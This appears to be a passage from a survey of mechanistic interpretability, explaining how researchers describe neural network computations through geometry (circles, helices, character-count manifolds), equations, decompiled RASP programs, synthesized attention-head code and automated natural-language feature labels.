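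The method could also help with language models, where other heads often compensate when a researcher ablates one, but the published tests cover image classifiers and the retina. A path's score is a single number for a given input or set of inputs, so a complete list of paths would not give us the function either.

### When a wiring diagram is enough

A wiring diagram can explain a non-spatial computation if it also shows what each node calculates and has few enough steps for a person to follow. A diagram of the distance network easily meets both conditions if we label each neuron and the output with the formula it calculates. Anyone can then work out the answer for a new pair of numbers. Nobody could predict the result for (3, 5) if we replaced those formulas with the edge strengths for (5, 3).

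The GPT-2 circuit has few steps, and their descriptions let a reader predict which name the model will output but not how strongly it will favor that name, which is enough for some purposes. The 150-piece graph for "her" is too long to follow and doesn't show how the pieces combine.

Modular addition shows why the labels in a circuit diagram matter more than the connections. In a small network trained on this task, each hidden neuron can receive information about both inputs, a and b, and affect every possible answer. A diagram of the connections would therefore look much the same for addition as for subtraction, even though the neurons calculate different functions of a and b. Labelling hundreds of neurons one at a time would make the diagram too long to be useful, but one formula can cover them all if they calculate the same kind of function.

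## Circles, helices and other geometric descriptions

In a network trained on modular addition, one kind of formula, derived from a circle, describes most of the hidden neurons. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the circle forms only during training, and researchers have to find it in the activations.

Researchers usually start with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network assigns to its input symbols. With 113 symbols and 128 numbers in each list, the embeddings are 113 points in a space of 128 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three directions keeps as much of the spread as possible. A Fourier transform instead finds which waves describe how the embeddings change as we count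 from 0 to 112. If a few frequencies are enough, the points lie on circles, because the coordinates of a point moving round a circle rise and fall as waves.

### The Clock algorithm

On a 12-hour clock face, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The two angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 1 is at 30°. Removing the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 12 from 13.

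For addition modulo p, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that says how many times the numbers go round the circle. A network stores a point as its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), so it can't simply add the angles. But two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

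The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, 1 o'clock scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found five circles in a one-layer transformer, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (Grokking is a sudden jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones.) If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

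The researchers trained this transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, and it learned to add the rest. Its embeddings contained only six sizeable frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five. Of its 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores clearly worsened the network's performance. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

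This is good evidence that the network uses circles and that its scores have the form cos(w(a + b − c)). The evidence about how it gets from two points to their sum is weaker. The neurons' combined activations contain cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), but Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the step that applies the identities. A different procedure for that step could pass many of the same tests.

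### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described such a procedure in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply two input-dependent quantities because a head scales the information it copies by an attention weight. The other had fixed attention, which could only average the two embeddings.

On the clock face, the average of two points is the point halfway between them. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195°, close to the rim, and doubling this gives 390°, which is also 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of a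 pizza, so the network has to work out which slice contains the midpoint. Its middle layer does this by doubling the angle, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 but 0.97 for 6 and 7. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint on this circle doesn't show whether their sum is 8 or 10.

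Both algorithms start from the same circles, so a plot of the embeddings doesn't show which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for predictions on which the two formulas differ. The score of the right answer depends on a − b in the Pizza formula but not in the Clock formula. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the score depends only on a − b, to 1, where a − b makes no difference. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

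If a network only averages its inputs, a small change to the embedding of a has the same effect as the same change to the embedding of b. The gradients with respect to the two embeddings had a similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other.

With all but one circle removed from its embeddings, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers opposite each other on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the one-circle scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

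### Whether the two algorithms are really different

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction. They downloaded a trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and grouped the hidden neurons by frequency. For every pair of numbers, they plotted the weighted sums that enter a group of neurons. If a network had already added the angles by this stage, as the Clock algorithm requires, the points would lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

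The researchers then compared hundreds of trained networks and found that ordinary and fixed attention gave almost the same arrangement. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, had a different shape. Its points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each number.

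*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, one can recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Each circle narrows the answer in a similar way, and together the circles leave one candidate.

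The disc is strong evidence against the Clock as an account of what enters the hidden neurons, even in networks that seemed clear examples of it. It doesn't contradict the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured, because those are in the outputs and gradients. It seems safest to say that both networks use circles. They may also share an algorithm, broadly described, and differ in how much their scores depend on a − b.

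### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, and their sums don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

To find a shape, they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. It showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. PCA on the numbers from 0 to 99 showed that they also lay roughly along a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers added a wave that repeats every 100 numbers and fitted this formula to the activations:

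helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, sin(2πa/100)].

The list has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle, and the matrix C places them in the residual stream. On the circle for 10, the number 37 is at 252°, along with 7 and 97, because all three end in 7. On the circle for 2, it is at the same point as the other odd numbers. The line and the circle for 100 separate 37 from 97.

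To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer at the best layer for each method.

| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix formula | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
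| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial of the same size | 3.09 |

The helix formula did better than PCA with nine dimensions, even though PCA keeps as much of the variance as nine dimensions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of the numbers. But the helix did worse than PCA on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0 for x, so these tasks probably use something about numbers that the formula leaves out.

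Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds using a version of the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that into the answer. The helix for a + b fits the activations at the last token well, and at some layers its nine numbers did better than 27 principal components. This helix had less effect on the output in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods that a model combines.

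They also admit that they don't know how the MLPs make the helix for a + b. They suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities but couldn't find that calculation in the model. The geometry therefore describes the input and output of the central step, but the step itself is still a guess. This gap is serious after the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, since other procedures might produce the same helix.

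### Counting characters with a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first online October 2025) gives the most complete geometric account of a language model. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, a task with no arithmetic in its prompt. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line before the current one exceeds a fixed number of characters.

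A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives a list of tokens that don't show their length. In one prompt, lines can hold 50 characters, and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum", which would bring it to 51 with the space, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 and fit. The model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

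The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found ten sparse features that followed the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. Usually two or three were active at once, so their relative strengths could indicate the position more exactly.

They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and within them the averages formed a single twisting curve. Researchers call such a curve or surface, along which one continuous quantity changes, a feature manifold. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features.

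A linear probe alone would not have revealed this shape. It explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, which is also consistent with the model storing the count along a straight line. A line with 150 distinguishable positions would have to be very long, and the activations for high counts would be enormous. Using a separate dimension for each count would take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without either problem.

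Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the dimensions that held it had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

### Rotating one curve against another

The line width has its own curve, which the model stores at the ends of earlier lines. Certain attention heads compare the width with the count by rotating one curve against the other. Suppose both curves were circles on which each character took up 2°. A count of 42 would be at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. If a head rotated the count by 16°, the two would line up when exactly eight characters remained, whatever the width. The real curves twist more, but the principle is the same. The highest similarity between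 count and width was about 0.25 in the residual stream and almost 1 after the rotation.

One such head isn't enough, because its output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. Other heads rotate by different amounts and are most sensitive at other distances. The sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter.

To determine whether the next word fits on the line, the model stores the remaining space and the word's length in directions nearly at right angles. If we plot one against the other, a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers found such a boundary from averages in three dimensions and tested it on real text. Given one place where a line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

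The count comes from many attention heads. Each important head in the first layer estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplies that by about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer explained 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explained 97%.

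### Illusions for a language model

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict a mistake by the model. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break. In records of changes to computer code, some of them attend instead to the symbol "@@", which marks a place where counting might restart. When the researchers put "@@" into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

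They compare this to a visual illusion, such as the one where arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. To check that "@@" wasn't disruptive merely because it was out of place, they tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly from code, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that diverted the heads' attention more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

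This is better evidence than a close fit to the curve, because nobody used these prompts to build the account. It mainly tests the part about counting from the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a next word that takes more than one token.

### The complexity tax

The ten features and the curve describe the same activations, and Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual. We can read the count either from the active features and their strengths or from a position on the curve. If the features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 are about equally active, the count is around 50, which is a point on the curve between those two features.

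The geometric description requires a reader to learn less. If the line width also had ten features, a graph might need 100 edges to show how a single head compares the count with the width. In the geometric description, the head rotates one curve by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues use "complexity tax" for the needless complexity that a true explanation takes on when it breaks one object into many pieces.

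This duality might also connect two accounts of addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has a "6 + 9" feature, while the helix for GPT-J represents a last digit as an angle. Features for pairs of digits could cover the surface that two such angles define, just as ten features cover the curve for character counts. This is a guess, since the two studies examined different models.

The geometric description was harder to find, however. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked or where. They expected the line width to be stored throughout the text, but the model stores it only at line breaks. They identified the right quantities from the sparse features. For the choice of the word "aluminum", they had no curve and relied on features alone.

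### Finding curves without labels

We can average the activations for each character count only if we already know that the count matters and can calculate it. We can't do this for most of what a language model represents. Two studies from 2026 look for manifolds without specifying the variable in advance.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) first used labels to show that the shapes are common. In Llama3.1-8B, days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours formed curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average gradually changed the model's answers.

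They then asked how a sparse autoencoder represents such a shape. A few features can together cover the space that contains the shape, or each feature can cover one stretch of the shape, as in the line-breaking study. They found a mixture of both, with many overlapping features, so no single feature reveals the shape. This could also explain why features change between training runs, since a curve can be divided into stretches in many equally good ways.

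To find which features belong to the same shape, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, originally developed by physicists to describe magnets. It gives every pair of features a number that is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Both kinds of pair can belong to one curve. For example, features for 40 and 50 characters often occur together, while features for 10 and 100 never should. On artificial data made from known shapes, the method recovered both the groups of features and the shapes. The researchers call it unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things, but they think grouping features this way is the best option until someone develops a better kind of dictionary.

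*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) proposes an autoencoder that uses squares and products of the activation's coordinates. An ordinary feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't pick out a circle. On a circle of radius 1, x² + y² equals 1 at every point, so a single dictionary entry built from these squares can describe the entire circle. On language models, entries that combined several squares gave a lower reconstruction error than entries with only one. Different versions of the autoencoder learned different dictionaries but found the same subspace.

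They applied the method to the language model Qwen 3.5. In two hand-picked examples, one entry was active on years and the other on words related to the United States. A person has to look at each shape and work out what changes along it, which is easy for years because we already know their order.

Listing numbers in the wrong order can hide a shape. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, and concluded that their method was unlike the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from listing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power. It is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If we place the numbers round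 a circle in the order of these powers, multiplication becomes a rotation. When the numbers are ordered this way, a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 turns out to use only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups.

### What a drawing leaves out

Even when a drawing plots the right variable in the right order, it usually shows only part of the shape. The five circles in the transformer that adds modulo 113 together need ten dimensions. The numbers 7 and 15 are next to each other on the circle with k = 14, about 3° apart, but they are 172° apart on the circle with k = 35. A drawing of either circle alone would mislead us about how the network represents these two numbers.

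The curve for character counts has a similar problem. Its first three dimensions look like a helix and the next three like a more complicated tangle. The curve also has ripples, so that counts far apart can point in somewhat similar directions, but these may have little to do with counting. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The simulation involved no counting, but the points also settled into a rippled curve, so we should expect ripples whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions.

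Like an attribution map, a shape can be the same for addition and subtraction. On the clock face, 3 − 10 is 90° minus 300°, or −210°. This is the same angle as 150°, which is the position of 5, the right answer. A network that subtracts could therefore have the same circle of embeddings as one that adds.

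## Equations and programs

Equations can distinguish a network that adds from one that subtracts, even if both have the same circle of embeddings. A network that scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) adds, and one that uses cos(w(a − b − c)) subtracts. People can use an equation or a program without picturing it, so these formats can describe computations that are non-spatial in any of the three senses.

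### Neurons as terms of an integral

Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. gave equations for the inputs and outputs of the middle layer of a modular addition network. They checked that the layer maps one to the other by running it on every input, which confirms the result but doesn't explain how the neurons produce it. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal et al., 2024) explains this step for a transformer that uses the Pizza algorithm to add modulo 59. The algorithm averages two points on a circle and then doubles the angle of the midpoint.

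The middle layer has 512 neurons, and most respond mainly to a single frequency. Each neuron has its own angle, φ. Apart from a factor that depends only on a − b, the neuron's activation is proportional to max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and its weight to the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). In the trained weights, the angle on the output side was almost exactly twice the angle on the input side, and the neurons' angles were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

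Students of calculus learn to estimate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles. Yip and colleagues found that the layer does much the same. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the product of the two expressions above and whose width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. With more and more neurons, the total for one frequency would approach

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

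where φ runs once around the circle.

On the 12-hour clock face, suppose twelve neurons have angles 30° apart. For 5 + 7, the rectangles for the right answer, 12 o'clock, add up to 0.715, while the exact area is about 0.667. With 24 neurons, the total is 0.678. For 6 o'clock, on the opposite side, the totals are the same size but negative.

This account lets us bound the layer's error without running the layer. The height of the curve changes at most twice as fast as φ, so the error of each rectangle can't exceed an amount that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. Adding up these amounts, with an allowance for angles that aren't exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The sum has about 512 terms, roughly one per neuron, whereas running the neurons on all 3,481 input pairs means calculating almost 1.8 million activations.

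Yip and colleagues measured the error relative to the average size of the integral, so an explanation that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. Their bound was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the true error, which they found by trying every input, was 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is loose because rectangles that overshoot and undershoot partly cancel, and they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. They also trained 151 networks from different starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency for its input and its output, and for 82% of the frequencies in those networks the true errors were below 0.1.

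The equations also explained why the Clock formula fitted the main network's scores better than the Pizza formula (98% of the variation against 86%), even though the network uses the Pizza algorithm. The function max(0, x) is the sum of |x|/2 and x/2, and Yip and colleagues looked at the two parts separately. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in what the |x|/2 part contributes. The x/2 part adds a smaller term, which helps the right answer most when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza formula can't distinguish the answers.

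### Permutations of five objects

Modular addition still starts from circles, which are easy to draw, but rearranging five objects is harder to picture. There are 120 ways to rearrange, or permute, five objects, and doing one permutation after another has the same effect as a single permutation. The order matters, since swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, while the same swaps in reverse order give CABDE. The permutations, with this way of combining them, form the group S5. A network trained on S5 receives two permutations as arbitrary symbols and must output their combination, so it has 14,400 possible inputs.

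The permutations of four objects can be pictured as rotations of a cube. A cube has four long diagonals, and each of its 24 rotations rearranges them in a different way, so combining two permutations is like turning the cube twice. In three dimensions, the rotations of an icosahedron match only 60 of the 120 permutations of five objects. Picturing all 120 takes at least four dimensions, where each permutation rearranges five arrows of equal length that point outwards in evenly spaced directions.

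Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found such arrangements in the weights of trained networks. They could draw a tetrahedron for the permutations of four objects, and an icosahedron for 60 of the 120 permutations of five objects. They couldn't draw the arrangement for all 120, but they could still write an equation for what the network does with it.

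### Three accounts of the same kind of network

Two groups had already explained networks trained on S5. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, a square table of numbers that specifies how to move every point in a space. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation, and the network scores each possible answer by comparing its matrix with this one. For the four-dimensional matrices, the score is the number of objects that the possible answer and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. The Clock algorithm is a special case of this method, in which the matrices rotate a circle.

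In their main network, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One was the four-dimensional family, and the other consists of single numbers, 1 or −1, that record whether a permutation takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Scores rebuilt from these two families alone gave a loss 70% lower than the network's real scores. The embeddings occupied only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, the number needed for a four-by-four matrix and a single number.

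Stander and colleagues (2023) proposed another mechanism, which Wu and colleagues summarise. In this account, each neuron tests one fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it sends object 2 to place 4. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If it doesn't, the neuron becomes active and favours the 96 answers that send object 2 elsewhere over the 24 that send it to place 4.

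Wu and colleagues found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. In their own account, every neuron belongs to a pair of the five arrows, b and b′, which makes 25 pairs. Together the neurons give a possible answer the score

−Σ (b · Mb′) × max(0, a · (b − b′)),

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs and a is a direction that the network has learned. M is the matrix for the difference between the possible answer and the right one, so it moves nothing if the answer is right. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is 1 if they point the same way, and −¼ if they are different arrows from the set of five.

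If the answer is right, b · Mb′ is 1 only when b and b′ are the same arrow, and then the other factor is zero. None of the other pairs can lower the score. If the answer is wrong, M moves some arrows onto different ones, and some pairs of different arrows then lower the score. For example, suppose the dot products of the five arrows with a are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The right answer scores 5. The score falls to 3.75 if M swaps the first two arrows, and to 0 if M swaps the first and the last.

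Chughtai and colleagues had observed that networks learn this family of four-dimensional matrices much more often than a second family of the same size. The equation also explains this difference, because the second family needs at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

### Comparing the accounts with proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning each into a proof of the network's accuracy, where a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee indicate better understanding. Their own proof builds an ideal network that follows the equation exactly. This network's score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so a single run checks the ideal network on all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs for which a gap of that size could not change the answer.

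The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. Checking every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of the failures didn't fit the explanation. In some, the direction a varied between pairs of arrows, and in others, some pairs had no neuron. Leaving out the networks with these faults raised the average guaranteed accuracy from 50.4% to 91.7%.

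A proof based on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also report getting no useful guarantee from the matrix account alone, which leaves out how the neurons multiply the matrices.

These zeros don't refute the earlier accounts, because there is no fixed procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that, in their proof, they may have been too pessimistic about what Stander and colleagues left open. But the interventions Stander and colleagues used to support their account were also weak evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network the account can't describe, the results went in the same direction.

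### Translating a transformer into a program

A program is often more natural than an equation for tasks that involve a series of steps on a list, such as copying or sorting. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One instruction selects earlier tokens and another averages information from them, and together they do what an attention head does. A third changes the information at each position separately, as an MLP does.

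*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting such programs from trained networks. The method first translates the network's weights into a program, and this translation is exact if a fixed multiplication can replace one of the network's scaling steps. The program has separate lines for each path that information can take, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then removes lines that hardly affect the output and tries to replace tables of learned numbers with standard instructions, such as "select the tokens that equal this one". The researchers count the result as a success if the program gives exactly the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

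They applied the method to small transformers, each trained on one task with inputs of up to about 50 tokens. Two of the networks were trained to find the most frequent character in a string. Their exact translations had 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. Each program calculates how often each character occurs, uses these frequencies as scores, and picks the character with the highest score.

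Another program copies a string in which no symbol occurs twice. At each position, it records the previous symbol. To continue the copy, it finds the position where the recorded symbol matches the one it has just written, and copies the symbol there. If the string is F C K and the program has just written C, it copies K next, because C is recorded at K's position. The induction heads in GPT-2 work the same way, but nobody had to search for the mechanism in this program.

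The method works mainly on networks that can handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which the researchers had such a network, and failed on the other three. They also tested it on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings of properly nested brackets. It succeeded on 9 of the 14 languages for which a network could handle longer strings, and on none of the other three.

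Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to extract a short program from a network that doesn't run one, so a failure is evidence about the network. This is reasonable, but it may not account for the five languages on which the method failed even though the networks handled longer strings. The method can also fail for technical reasons. In one network trained on nested brackets, for example, a fixed multiplication couldn't replace the scaling step. The researchers think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

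### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a narrower aim but worked with ordinary language models. They tried to explain only which tokens each attention head attends to, not what it copies from them. They recorded every head's attention weights in four models on a collection of simple stories. They then gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of each head's strongest weights and asked it for a Python function that would produce the same weights from the text alone. They ended up with one program for each of the 1,664 heads across the four models.

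A program's score compares its attention weights with the head's. It is the sum of the smaller weight at each position divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or 67%. With the best program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. The programs fitted BERT less well, perhaps because its heads can also attend to later words.

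The researchers then replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on multiple-choice tests didn't fall significantly until the researchers had replaced 30 to 40% of the heads. When they used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced.

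These results look weaker when we compare them with deleting the heads. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion and replacement had nearly the same effect for roughly the first half of GPT-2's heads and the first third of TinyLlama's. Many of the best-matched heads seem to attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, so a model can keep working after they are replaced even if the programs are wrong. The heads replaced later are better evidence, because there the programs clearly did better than deletion.

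### Formulas for clinical networks

A formula can also stand in for an entire network. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted at most one unusual relationship in each set of patients. In some sets, a made-up laboratory value v added 0.9 × max(0, v − 6) to the log-odds of death, so values up to 6 had no effect and a value of 9 added 2.7. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to imitate each network with a short formula made of straight lines, thresholds and products. A formula passed if its version of the planted effect had the right direction and was at least half as large as the network's.

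When Astra had only the weights, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it recovered the threshold in all three runs, but a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three. In the failed runs, it worked out how the network behaves near one typical patient and applied the result to all patients.

When Astra could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. Its formulas explained 88% to 98% of the variation in the networks' outputs. It did equally well when it could use the calculator to get the network's predictions but not its weights. Such a formula can help someone check a clinical model, but it summarises the model's behaviour and may not resemble anything inside the model. These networks were also easy to summarise, because Liu and Yang had generated the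 patients' outcomes with a simple formula.

### Testing code by substitution

The main strength of equations and programs is that they can replace what they explain. If a researcher labels an attention head "attends to the subject of the sentence", someone still has to decide how much attention the label predicts for each word. A Python function gives exact values, which researchers can insert directly into the model. This leaves less room to reinterpret the explanation after seeing the result.

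But code can pass this test by reaching the same result in another way. The false squaring account of the distance network, for example, would pass if it replaced the whole network. Replacing a smaller part is a harder test. Code that replaces only neuron A has to give 2 on (5, 3) and 0 on (3, 5), because neuron B and the output still work as before. Even then, the code may calculate these values differently from the neuron.

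The RASP programs are less prone to this problem than the Python ones. They begin as exact translations of the weights, so most of what remains in them corresponds to something in the network, although the standard instructions only approximate what they replace. The Python programs have no such connection and calculate attention directly from the text, sometimes with language-analysis software, whereas a head uses activations from earlier layers. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads may do similar things, or quite different programs may score well for the same head.

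### Code that is too long to read

Like the full trace of a computation, an exact program can be too long to understand. Pruning made the translation with 16 million lines short enough to understand because three lines were enough for the task. The integral for modular addition is an even better example of a short explanation, at least for a reader who knows some calculus, because one line describes how hundreds of neurons work together.

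The number of lines in a decompiled program can also be misleading, because one line may contain a table with an entry for every pair of symbols, or a learned function of any complexity. In the program for sorting numbers, no standard instruction could replace one of these functions, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from its outputs for a dozen sample inputs. They could read the tables because their tasks used few symbols. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table would have 2.5 billion entries.

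## Explanations in ordinary language

Most people find sentences easier to read than programs or integrals, and language models can now write large numbers of sentences about activations. They do this in two main ways. Automated labelling describes one feature across many inputs, while a natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation for one token of one input.

### Labelling features automatically

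To label a sparse feature, a program collects passages that strongly activate it, and a language model reads them and writes a description. A second model then sees only the description and some new passages, and guesses how active the feature is on each word. The description scores well if the guesses match the real activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces this procedure to OpenAI's 2023 work on single neurons in GPT-2. Other researchers later applied it to sparse features.

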